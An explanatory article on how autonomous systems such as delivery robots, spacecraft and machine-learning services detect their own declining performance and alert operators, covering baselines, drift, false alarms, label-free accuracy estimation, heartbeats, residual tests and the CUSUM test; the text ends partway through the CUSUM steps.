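# How autonomous systems detect their own declining performance and alert human operators

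## What it means for a system to monitor its own performance

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for a time without a person directing each step. Examples include delivery robots, driverless cars, space probes, chemical plant controllers and AI services that answer customers' questions. The operator is the person responsible for the system while it runs, whether on site or remotely. Because operators do not direct each step, they may well be looking elsewhere when the system begins to perform badly. A monitor, located inside the system or beside it, checks whether the system is still performing as it should and alerts a person or another machine if it is not.

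To judge how well a system is performing, a monitor compares its current performance with a standard, usually a record of normal performance called a baseline. Degradation is any fall below the baseline, sudden or gradual.

Several fields developed monitoring separately. Spacecraft and aircraft engineers needed it because nobody can inspect a probe in person once it is in space. A draft handbook from NASA (2012) calls this work fault management and lists older names for much the same work, including fault protection, health management and safing. Refineries and chemical plants put alarms on temperatures and pressures in their control rooms. Software companies built monitoring into how they release and run programs. This movement was taking shape as "DevOps" by 2008, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US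 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from data, later produced its own version, "MLOps".

### Healthy parts and a failing task

A hypothetical company runs 200 delivery robots that each make 50 deliveries a day, for a total of 10,000. A delivery fails when a robot gets stuck at a kerb, goes to the wrong door or brings the parcel back. Normally 2% of deliveries fail, which is 200 a day across the fleet, or an average of one per robot.

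The company can check component health, such as whether the camera has power and the battery holds its charge. It can also check task performance, which here means whether parcels arrive. Component checks are easy to automate and give immediate results, so it is tempting to use them instead of checking the task.

The last flight of Ingenuity, NASA's small Mars helicopter, may show how a system's performance can decline while its parts still work. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the explanation that investigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the helicopter, consider most likely, though the data leave room for others. Ingenuity navigated by tracking visual features on the ground with a downward-looking camera. The designers had flat, pebbly ground in mind, and the method was more than good enough for the five flights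 they had planned. By its 72nd flight, in January 2024, the helicopter had reached steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. About 20 seconds after take-off, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter came down with too much sideways speed and hit a slope, and its rotor blades snapped. On this account, nothing had to break before the landing, and a test of the camera alone could have found no fault, because the ground had changed and the camera had not.

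Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. They call these silent failures because no error message appears.

Component checks are still useful. *Integrating Self-Health Awareness in Autonomous Systems* (Reichard, 2002) describes degradation as starting in a material or a part and spreading until it affects what the whole vehicle can do. A bearing's vibration may change well before its temperature does, and long before a delivery fails. But Reichard also insists that health is only half of the information, and that the other half is demand. For example, a worn battery may be adequate for a flat route but not for a hilly one.

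*Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026), a report on automated vehicles, recommends that engineers work both top-down and bottom-up. They start with what the vehicle must achieve and ask how to observe it, and they also start with known faults and trace how each would affect the whole vehicle.

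Terminology varies between fields. NASA defines a failure as "the unacceptable performance of an intended function" and a fault as the physical or logical cause of a failure. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) treats a fault as a state of the system and a failure as an event that may follow. Schubert and colleagues use "failure" for the loss of a function and "degradation" for its weakening. The broader sense of degradation given above covers both, which suits monitoring because nobody knows how far performance will fall when it starts to decline.

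### Sudden, gradual and intermittent trouble

The way performance declines matters as much as how far it declines. *Optimizing Lead Time in Fall Detection for a Planar Bipedal Robot* (2023), a study of two-legged walking robots, uses the standard classification of faults by how they develop over time. Abrupt faults appear suddenly, and in these robots they typically come from a shove or an unexpected collision. Incipient faults develop gradually, and intermittent faults come and go.

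An abrupt failure, then, is degradation that happens in one step. Drift is degradation, or a change in the system's inputs, that builds up gradually. The delivery company has one of each:

- One robot's camera mount works loose, and overnight its failure rate jumps from 2% to 30%.
- Over a season, the whole fleet slides from 2% to 3%, perhaps because fallen leaves hide the kerbs.

The robot with the loose camera now fails 15 times a day instead of once, which is easy to see in its own record. But it adds only 14 failures to the fleet's usual daily total of 200, and that total already varies by about that much by chance, so a monitor that watches only the total will miss the fault. The slide adds 100 failures a day to the fleet's total, but each robot's average rises only from one failure a day to one and a half. No single robot's record looks alarming, so a monitor that checks each robot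 separately will be very slow to detect the slide.

Intermittent faults have features of both abrupt failure and gradual drift. Each episode begins abruptly, but averaged over a month the episodes can resemble a mild drift, and the fault may be gone by the time a technician looks. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, give the example of satellite positioning that cuts in and out in cluttered surroundings. The resulting position errors spread through the estimates that robots share, and coordination worsens without any explicit sign of failure. A robot that has failed completely stops sending wrong information, and Oğuz and colleagues note, drawing on earlier work, that swarms of this kind tolerate such a robot much better than one that is partly working.

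Gradual decline can also turn into abrupt failure. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and found a typical sequence. Small faults appear, and the system absorbs them. Later, users suffer while the system's failure detector still reports good health, a condition the paper calls gray failure. Finally, the system goes down and the detector registers it. Their example is a memory leak, a bug that makes a program hold on to memory it no longer needs until none is left. The leak looks like drift for most of that time, then like an abrupt failure when the system goes down.

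### From measurement to response

Detecting a change is one task in a chain of five: measure, decide, rank, deliver, respond.

A system that monitors its own performance must choose which signals to measure. The ideal signal is ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome, such as whether the customer got the parcel, but it often comes late or never. Schubert and colleagues discuss an automated car approaching a crosswalk. The car's key performance measure is the probability that it fails to detect a pedestrian, but it cannot measure that while driving. It needs proxy signals, which stand in for performance and can be measured immediately. These might be the uncertainty of the detection software, or the weather.

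The monitor must then determine whether the signals differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain. If they do, it has to rank the finding against everything else that needs attention. One useful measure is what NASA calls "time to criticality", which is how long a failure's effects take to spread and irrevocably compromise one of the system's objectives. A robot stopped on a tram line and a robot with a fading battery may both need help, but the first would need it much sooner.

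Delivery means getting the alert to a person or system that can act on it. The response may be a repair, a changed plan or a fallback, which is a simpler or safer mode for when the system can no longer do its task properly. Sometimes there is too little time for a person to respond. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity was on the ground about 12 seconds after its navigation lost track of the surface. During the later investigation, Mars was some 100 million miles away, and a radio signal takes about nine minutes to travel that far. Any useful response would have had to come from the helicopter itself.

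Reichard describes a simulation in which two underwater vehicles shared a search and handled a fault, from detection to response, without human involvement. When the health monitor on one vehicle detected that its power system was losing capacity, that vehicle's supervising program sent a message to the other vehicle, which took over a larger part of the search area. Commercial systems automate some of these steps more than others. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring machine learning and found broad, largely automated support for observing systems, detecting problems and reporting them. Setting up the monitor, investigating its reports and responding still depend heavily on people.

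### False alarms, missed detections and delay

A monitor can fail in more than one way. A false alarm is an alert when nothing relevant has changed. A missed detection is a real degradation that raises no alert. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the change and the alert.

Detecting a decline quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms because even a healthy robot's performance varies. Suppose the company's monitor alerts the operator whenever a robot fails three times in a day. The robot with the loose camera reaches three failures after only about ten deliveries. But a healthy robot whose failures occur at random also has three or more on about one day in thirteen. With 200 healthy robots, the operator would get about sixteen false alarms a day.

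So the company raises the limit to ten failures, and false alarms practically vanish. The robot with the loose camera now takes about 33 deliveries to set off an alert, more than three times as many as before. A robot with a milder defect that makes it fail 10% of the time would reach the limit on only about one day in forty. On most days it would lose five parcels without setting off an alert.

Collecting more observations before deciding reduces both false alarms and missed detections, because random variation averages out over a longer record, but it also delays detection. Improving all three at once requires a signal that separates healthy from unhealthy robots more sharply.

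Where to set the limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. False alarms waste the time people spend checking them, and they can also cause people to miss real problems. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's guide to running large software services, warns that when alerts interrupt staff too often, people start to second-guess or skim them and may ignore a real one.

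### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can sit inside a component, next to it on the same machine, or outside with the operator.

A monitor inside the system is closest to the evidence. Reichard's design puts small processors next to the sensors, where they can analyse vibration signals sampled tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second. They send a few tens of bytes of conclusions instead of hundreds of kilobytes of raw data, a roughly ten-thousandfold reduction that matters a lot over an underwater or radio link. The weakness is that each monitor covers only a small part of the system. A monitor in a wheel motor can report on the motor, but it has no information about whether the robot is at the right door.

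A monitor on the same machine as the components can combine their signals. If the wheels report forward motion while the camera image stays still, the robot is probably stuck, and neither signal shows that alone. Reichard expects combining signals to catch more faults and reduce false alarms. However, the monitor shares a battery and perhaps a computer with the system it monitors, so a single failure can disable both.

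A monitor outside the system can measure what customers care about. Google distinguishes white-box monitoring, which uses measurements from a system's internals, from black-box monitoring, which tests behaviour as a user would see it. White-box monitoring can reveal problems before they happen. Google considers black-box monitoring fairly useless for this, but a black-box alert means that something is going wrong now. An outside monitor also depends on a working connection. If a robot stops reporting, it may be broken or may only have lost its signal in a tunnel.

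A monitor on a separate machine can still miss a failure that affects users, as one of Huang and colleagues' cases shows. Azure rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. A manager program on a separate machine checked their health through heartbeats, regular signals that mean "still running". After one virtual machine moved to a new host, it lost its network connection. Its heartbeats kept arriving because they travelled by a local route through the host instead of the network that customers used. The manager program kept recording the machine as healthy, and recovery did not begin until a user complained. Huang and colleagues propose probes that imitate users' traffic, but they caution that too much probing adds load to a system that may already be struggling.

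### Monitoring AI systems after release

Rao and colleagues have tried to map the kinds of monitoring used for AI systems in particular. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants by their count, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme. The report covers AI systems already in at least partial use and the components they interact with directly, but leaves out wider matters such as economic trends. It focuses mainly on generative AI, which produces text or images, though Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other kinds of AI. They arrive at six categories of monitoring, each illustrated below with an example from the delivery fleet.

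| Category | What it asks | In the delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do parcels still arrive at the right door? |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure give consistent service? | Do the robots keep their data connection? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Can the operator tell why a robot stopped? |
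| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Could a stranger send a robot false orders? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Do the robots keep to the pavement speed limit? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do the robots crowd out people in wheelchairs? |

Declining performance falls mostly under the functionality category, where Rao and colleagues record basic difficulties in setting baselines and thresholds, detecting drift, and working without ground truth. They describe best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology as nascent across all six categories. Their report compiles accounts of the problem from practitioners and papers but does not test any monitoring method, so it cannot show which ones work.

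Naveed and colleagues come closer to answering that question by counting evaluations. Of their 94 sources, 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate the monitor in live production. There is even less evidence for generative AI, and much of it consists of claims by the companies that sell the tools.

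## Choosing what to measure when the right answer is not known

Measuring a system's performance by counting the tasks it gets right requires ground truth, which is usually late, expensive or missing while the system is running.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical delays in learning the right answer. A bank may learn of a fraudulent payment only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback. A subscription service can't be sure that a customer has left until the customer has been inactive for a while. A lender may wait months to find out that a borrower has defaulted.

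Sometimes the ground truth never becomes available. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many radar targets appear at unpredictable times and places, so nobody can check on the spot whether the radar missed one. A system's own actions can also remove the evidence. For example, a bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was legitimate. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources and found 15 that reported missing ground truth as a problem and only eight that addressed any part of it.

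### Seven signals, from direct to indirect

The delivery company could measure any of the signals below, which run roughly from the most direct evidence of performance to the least.

| Signal | In the delivery fleet | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | Customers report missing parcels | Failures that matter to customers | Unreported failures | Waiting |
| Random sample checked by people | Staff review photos of 100 deliveries a day | Any failure visible to the checker | Rare failures | Staff time |
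| Disagreement | Camera and satellite positioning give different locations | A fault in one source | Errors that both sources share | A second sensor or model |
| Residual | A trip takes 25 minutes, not the predicted 18 | Performance that is poor for the conditions | Faults hidden by a bad prediction | Building and updating the prediction |
| Model's confidence | The software is unsure which door is right | Ambiguous inputs | Confident mistakes | Very little |
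| Change in inputs | Camera images are darker than last month | New conditions, broken data feeds | Changes in what counts as right | Investigating harmless changes |
| Signs of progress | Deliveries completed per hour | Stuck or circling robots | Work completed wrongly | Very little |

The company cares about real outcomes, but a monitor that relies on them always detects problems late. If customers take two days to report a missing parcel, the robot with the loose camera, which fails 15 times a day, will have lost about 30 parcels by the time the first reports come in. The count can also be wrong. If only half of the affected customers complain, a 2% failure rate looks like 1%, and a change in how readily people complain looks like a change in the robots' performance.

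Staff can produce ground truth on demand by checking a small sample of deliveries. The sample needs to be random, because staff who check only the deliveries flagged by an automatic monitor will learn how many of its alerts were false but not how many failures it missed. For this reason, Naveed and colleagues recommend checking some unflagged cases as well. A slow decline may still take many days of checking to show, because a sample of 100 deliveries contains an average of two failures at a 2% failure rate and three at 3%.

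A system can measure how often two sources disagree without knowing the right answer, but this measure misses the errors they share. Suppose two versions of the door-recognition software answer the question "Is this the right door?" and each is wrong on 10 doors out of 100. If they share seven of those errors, they disagree on only six doors. The disagreement rate equals each version's error rate only if they share exactly five. Zang and colleagues warn that two models with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes when conditions change, so their disagreement can understate the error rate. Different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and wheel counters, are less likely to fail together.

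A system can also check its earlier detections against later ones. *Meets Expectations*, a 2026 conference paper on automated vehicles by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, gives the example of a car that detects an object at 10 metres after failing to detect it consistently at 20 metres, in conditions where it should have. The later detection provides ground truth for the earlier images. This check requires few resources, but it can't reveal a pedestrian the car never detected.

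A residual, the difference between predicted and observed behaviour, is useful because raw performance can mislead when conditions change. Borth and colleagues describe a car whose camera lens becomes scratched just as the season brings better weather. The scratches reduce the number of pedestrians the car detects and the weather increases it, so the total may look normal. The researchers therefore use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, to predict what the detection rate should be in the current conditions. In one worked example, the detection rate was too low even though the rain was within acceptable limits and the lens had no heavy scratches. The calculation attributed the shortfall to a poor signal-to-noise ratio in more than 53% of the input, which pointed to a lens or signal-processing fault. The researchers set some of the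 network's probabilities from simulated driving, so the accuracy of those predictions depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

Confidence is the probability a machine-learning model assigns to its answer being correct. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. But a model that is well calibrated on its training data may not stay so in new conditions, where models tend to become overconfident, according to Zang and colleagues. This makes confidence less reliable when conditions change, which is when monitoring matters most.

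Signs of progress are so simple that they are easy to overlook. A count of completed deliveries can reveal within minutes that a robot is circling a car park, although the count would still include a parcel left at the wrong door. Tracking progress also helps with AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Naveed and colleagues note that an agent's final response can hide loops, unnecessary tool use or a partly completed task. A record of each step can reveal these problems.

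### Why a change in the inputs may do no harm

Inputs are always available, so many monitors compare current inputs with those from training and raise an alert when they differ. Whether the difference matters depends on how well the system handles each kind of input, because the overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each kind, weighted by how common that kind is.

Suppose a company's delivery robots fail on 1% of deliveries by day and 3% after dark, and make half their deliveries at each time, so the overall failure rate is 2%. If the company moves to 80% night deliveries, the rate rises to 2.6%. If the robots instead fail on 2% of deliveries at any hour, the same move leaves the rate at 2%. The camera images become much darker on average in both cases, so an alert based on the images would be identical, even though the failure rate rises only in the first.

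Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same, because the right answer has changed. The managers of an apartment building might start asking for parcels to be left at the back entrance. The robots' images, addresses and routes are the same as before, but the front door is now the wrong place to leave a parcel. Researchers call this change in the relationship between inputs and right answers concept drift. A change in the inputs is called feature drift. Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift was among the properties monitored most often in their 94 sources, while concept drift was monitored in only two.

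Even when engineers know that a change in the inputs is harmful, they need to know its cause to decide how to respond. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 research papers, describes a website whose logs suddenly record fewer page visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily changed the mix of visitors, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case someone has to repair them. To tell these causes apart, engineers need information from outside the model, such as the dates of marketing campaigns and the error logs of the software that prepares the data.

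### Estimating accuracy without labels

Instead of looking for changes, a monitor can try to estimate the error rate itself. The simplest way is to average the model's confidence: an average of 90% suggests that 10% of answers are wrong. This fails if the model is overconfident. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a modification called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. It has four steps:

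1. Collect labelled examples that played no part in training, and work out the share that the model gets wrong.
2. Record the model's confidence on each example.
3. Find the threshold that puts the same share of examples below it. If the model gets 5% wrong, then 5% of the examples should fall below the threshold.
4. On new, unlabelled inputs, count the share that falls below the same threshold. This is the estimated error rate.

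Some answers below the threshold will be right, and some above it will be wrong. ATC's accuracy estimate stays correct only if these two groups remain equal in size when conditions change.

We can illustrate when they do with a simplified version of a model that Garg and colleagues analyse. Suppose the door-recognition software relies on two clues. The house number always supports the right answer, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 4 depending on how legible it is. The door's colour always has a strength of 1, but on 20% of deliveries it supports the wrong answer. The software chooses the answer with more support, and its confidence depends on how much more support that answer has than the other.

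When the colour is misleading, the software is wrong if the number's strength is below 1, which happens in a quarter of these cases, or 5% of all deliveries. The threshold must therefore be set so that 5% of deliveries have a gap below it, and a threshold of 0.5 does this. When the colour is misleading, the gap is below 0.5 if the number's strength is between 0.5 and 1.5, which is again a quarter of the cases. When the colour is helpful, the gap is never below 1.

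If the robots move to a district where the colour misleads on 60% of deliveries, the error rate rises to 15%. The share below the threshold also rises to 15%, so ATC's estimate is exactly right. If the robots instead stay in the original district, but dusk makes every number hard to read, with strengths between 0 and 1, the software is wrong whenever the colour misleads, which is on 20% of deliveries. Only half of these have a gap below 0.5, so ATC estimates an error rate of 10%. It misses the other half, which are confident mistakes, because there are no longer any correct answers below the threshold to offset them.

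In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC usually estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did. One test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and new images that other researchers had gathered in different ways. Estimates from the best version of ATC were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points for average confidence. ATC did worse when the new images showed varieties of a known category that were absent from training. Its average error then ranged from about 7 to 18 points, depending on the dataset, which was still smaller than the 22 to 30 points for average confidence.

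Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of change. In the apartment building example, the robots' images are the same before and after the building's rules change, so any calculation based on the images alone must give the same result both times, even though accuracy has fallen. Estimating accuracy therefore requires an assumption about what has changed and what has stayed the same.

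Leest and colleagues' 2026 paper measures what happens when that assumption is wrong. Their example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening falls, either because people really are listening less or because a database fault has replaced the activity of half the users with zeros. They tested two existing ways of estimating the model's performance from old labelled data:

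- Importance weighting gives more weight to old users who resemble the current ones. It assumes that people with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before, which suits a real change in behaviour.
- Optimal transport pairs each current record with an old one and keeps the old outcome. It assumes that only the records have changed, which suits a database fault.

The table gives the average error of each estimate and the error from assuming that performance has not changed. The performance measure is the F1-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are correct.

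| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database lost activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true but did worse than no estimate when it was false. When both changes happened together, the company would have been better off using neither method. Leest and colleagues propose recording which steps in the data pipeline have failed, reproducing those failures on old labelled data and then adjusting for changes in the population. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults, but it depends on engineers having instrumented the steps that fail.

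Other recent methods make different assumptions from ATC. Zang and colleagues compare a radar detector's output probabilities with the mix of labels in its training data, and treat a large difference as a sign of lost accuracy. Their method consistently beat rival estimators on a public set of radar measurements. But because it relies on the training mix, it would also underestimate a perfect detector's accuracy if real targets became more common than they were in training. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate confidence separately for each class of answer, because a rare class can otherwise distort the estimate.

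*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method that blends the answers of the model under test with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on a wide range of images and text. FRAP then measures how closely the tested model agrees with the blend and applies a threshold, as ATC does. Across 18 image tests, FRAP's average error was 6.53 percentage points, compared with about 8.5 for ATC and 6.72 for the best competing method. When the researchers replaced CLIP's answers with random ones, the error rose to 8.10, so most of the gain over ATC appears to come from CLIP's knowledge.

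FRAP was the most accurate method on only six of the 18 tests. On handwritten digits it was off by about 12 points, while plain average confidence was off by only 2. ATC was off by at least 10 points on digits in this study. In Garg and colleagues' own digit tests, ATC was off by less than 4 points and average confidence by about 15. The two studies tested different models, some of them only partly trained in the FRAP study, and that difference was enough to reverse the ranking. A good average on public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on a particular company's robots.

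### A detector that predicts its own bad frames

A model's confidence comes from the last stage of its calculations, but earlier stages may hold better evidence that something is wrong. Roboticists use the term introspective perception for systems that assess their own perception this way. *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) tested the idea on software that finds people and cars in road images.

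The researchers used two collections of driving images, KITTI and BDD. They trained the detector on 60% of the images and ran it on another 20%, for which they also had the right answers. They scored each image by the detector's mean average precision, which falls when the detector misses an object, reports one that isn't there or puts one in the wrong place. Images that scored below a chosen cut-off counted as failures. They then trained a second, smaller program to recognise these failures from the numbers in the last layer of the detector's image-processing network. Once trained, this program needs no right answers. They tested it on the remaining 20% of the images, and also on images from the other collection, to imitate an unfamiliar environment.

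The table gives results for the larger of the two detectors. The ranking score is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen bad frame as riskier than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ranking score, internal numbers | Ranking score, average confidence | Bad frames that drew a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.85 | 0.36 | 66% |
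| BDD | BDD | 0.80 | 0.67 | 52% |
| KITTI | BDD | 0.83 | 0.71 | 79% |
| BDD | KITTI | 0.59 | 0.57 | 81% |

The internal numbers were a better guide than average confidence in every case, and average confidence was worse than chance on KITTI. But the program still missed between a third and a half of the bad frames in familiar surroundings.

The warning rates in unfamiliar surroundings overstate how well the program works because they leave out false alarms. In the last row, the program warned about 81% of bad frames but could barely tell bad frames from acceptable ones. Given that warning rate, its ranking score of 0.59 means that it must also have warned about at least 28% of the acceptable frames. The approach also requires the detector's internal numbers and a labelled set of its past failures. Asking a language model to describe its own performance in words is a quite different approach,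 with its own problems.

### What practitioners do

In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work with machine learning, and 77% said they monitored their systems in operation. The researchers then asked those respondents how, and 47% reported automated monitoring, 19% manual monitoring, 9% reliance on user feedback and 2% a mixture. These figures add up to 77%, so they are shares of everyone surveyed. Among those who monitored, about 61% used automation, 25% worked manually and 12% relied on users.

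The sample was not random. The researchers recruited 63 respondents through social media, mostly by direct message on LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. More than a third of the respondents lived in Pakistan, and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. People who care about monitoring may have been more likely to reply, which would inflate the 77%. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in operation had no monitoring.

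The categories also describe how people monitor rather than what they measure. An automated monitor might compare predictions with real outcomes, or it might only track response times. Manual monitoring and user feedback are not clearly separate either. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a 136-paper review by much the same group, counts reliance on user feedback as a kind of manual monitoring, which would make the manual share of the survey 28%.

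Among respondents, 44% said that identifying and fixing a problem took one to two days, and about 40% said it took between three days and more than a week. The question combined detection with repair, so the answers don't show how much time each took.

Few survey respondents complained about missing ground truth. Problems with data quality and availability made up only 8% of the answers to an open question about the difficulties of monitoring, and only about a third of the participants answered it. The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that the problem is more common than the survey indicates. They found that monitoring depends heavily on proxy signals, and that existing approaches are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

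One suggested remedy is to check the proxies once ground truth arrives. A delivery company, for example, could record each day on which its monitor reported a change in the camera images, then compare those days with customers' reports of failures. If the images changed on 20 days and failures rose on only four of them, most of the alerts were false alarms. The company would also need to check the days without an alert, since only these can show which failures the monitor missed.

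## Detecting abrupt failures

The simplest way to detect an abrupt failure is to set a fixed limit on a measurement and alert the operator when the measurement crosses it. A delivery robot might raise an alert when a motor passes 80°C or the battery falls below 15%. Engineers only have to choose the limit and how often to check it. Fixed limits work well for quantities with a natural danger point, such as a motor's temperature.

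Fixed limits work badly when the normal value depends on what the system is doing. Suppose a robot's motor draws 2 amps on flat ground and 6 amps on a ramp. A limit of 7 amps prevents false alarms on ramps. But if a wheel jams on flat ground and doubles the current to 4 amps, the monitor misses the fault.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares a fixed limit with one that changes over the course of a task. It tests both on a detector that adds up how much a robot arm's planned movements change from one moment to the next. This total grows even when nothing is wrong, so a fixed limit has to be high enough to allow for the normal total at the end of the task. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, the robot took about 151 steps to finish, but with a fixed limit the average alert came at step 352. A limit that followed the normal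 total step by step brought the average forward to step 119. In a task of moving a drinks can, the changing limit made alerts earlier but less accurate.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A program that has crashed cannot report the crash, so a monitor also needs to detect when expected signals stop. A watchdog timer is a countdown that a program must keep restarting while it runs. If the program hangs, the countdown reaches zero, and the timer raises an alert or restarts the computer. Similarly, a robot can send regular messages, called heartbeats, over a network to a monitor elsewhere, which raises an alert when they stop.

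The settings are the interval between heartbeat signals and the number of missed signals that triggers an alert. Suppose each of the company's 200 robots sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds for 10 hours a day, and the network loses 1% of messages at random. The fleet sends 720,000 heartbeats a day, so an alert for every missed one would mean 7,200 false alarms a day. Waiting for three misses in a row would cut that to less than one a day, but the alert would come up to 30 seconds after a robot's last heartbeat, instead of 10.

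A heartbeat proves only that the part sending it still works. In the Azure case described earlier, heartbeats kept arriving from a virtual machine that customers could not reach. A watchdog has the same weakness if a separate program restarts its countdown on schedule, because the timer never runs out, even while the navigation program is stuck. A safer design restarts the countdown only after the robot has read its camera, updated its position and sent a command to its wheels. Heartbeat monitoring can also raise false alarms, because a network fault can block the heartbeats of 200 healthy robots at once.

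### Persistence filters

Waiting for three missed heartbeats is a persistence filter, which raises an alert only if a condition lasts. If a monitor takes a reading every *t* seconds and requires *k* bad readings in a row, the filter adds (*k* − 1) × *t* seconds of delay. If each reading independently has a probability *p* of being bad by chance, the probability of *k* bad readings in a row is *pᵏ*. With *p* at 1%, each extra reading required cuts false alarms a hundredfold.

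This calculation assumes that chance readings are independent, but they often are not. A robot that spends a minute in a tunnel misses about six heartbeats in a row, so a filter set to three will raise a false alarm every time. Persistence filters also tend to miss intermittent faults, because a single good reading resets the count.

A more forgiving version adds up the evidence over a sliding window of recent readings. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared this with judging each moment separately, using robots that pushed, stacked and folded objects. Without the window, detectors flagged most successful attempts as failures. The window greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed alerts only slightly.

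### Residual tests

A residual test can catch the jammed wheel that the fixed limit missed. The motor draws 4 amps on flat ground where a model predicts 2, which leaves a residual of 2 amps. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) explains that the basic methods first calculate residuals that respond to faults but not to noise, then use a statistical test to decide whether a residual is too large.

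The main settings are the model and the size of residual that triggers an alert, which engineers often express in standard deviations of the normal residual. Even limits that seem strict can produce many false alarms when a monitor checks often. If the residuals follow a normal distribution and the robot checks 10 times a second, they exceed three standard deviations by chance about 97 times an hour. They exceed five standard deviations only about once in 48 hours of operation, but a fleet of 200 robots working 10 hours a day would still raise about 41 false alarms daily.

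The model can be a full simulation of the system. *Design and Test of an Autonomy Monitoring Service to Detect Divergent Behaviors* (Almannaei, 2020), a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, ran a twin alongside a simulated fixed-wing drone and compared their positions, altitudes and other readings. The twin accounted for wind, which would otherwise have looked like a fault. The monitor detected every divergence in the tests, including those where an attack changed the drone's route. However, because the drone was simulated, its physics matched the twin's far better than a real aircraft's would. The control limit for normal variation in position also averaged 44.8 metres, which suggests that smaller deviations would be hard to tell from normal flight.

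Errors in the model are the usual cause of false alarms and missed failures. If a robot gets heavier tyres and nobody updates the model, every trip produces a large residual (the difference between predicted and measured behaviour), even though nothing has failed. A model can also share the system's faults. If a simulated twin runs the same autopilot software as the drone, a bug in that software can send both off course in the same way and leave no residual.

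Engineers can train a neural network to detect failures when the physics is hard to model. Stojcsics and colleagues trained one for an underwater robot with six thrusters. The network receives the commands sent to the thrusters and their actual rotation speeds, and identifies which thruster has weakened and by roughly how much. A second component estimates how reliable each diagnosis is, and the robot redistributes its thrust only if the diagnosis is reliable enough.

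### The cumulative sum test

None of these detectors makes good use of weak evidence that builds up over time. One failed delivery means little, and a faulty robot may never fail three times in a row. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence. It needs a normal failure rate, here 2%, and the failure rate of the fault that it should detect, here the 30% of the robot with the loose camera. It has four steps:

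1. For each delivery, calculate how much likelier the result is for a faulty robot than for a healthy one. A failure is 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15 times as likely. A success is 0.70 ÷ 0.98 = 0.714 times as likely.
2. Take the natural logarithm of this ratio, so that evidence from separate deliveries can be added together. A failure scores +2.708 and a success scores −0.336.
3. Add the score to the running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
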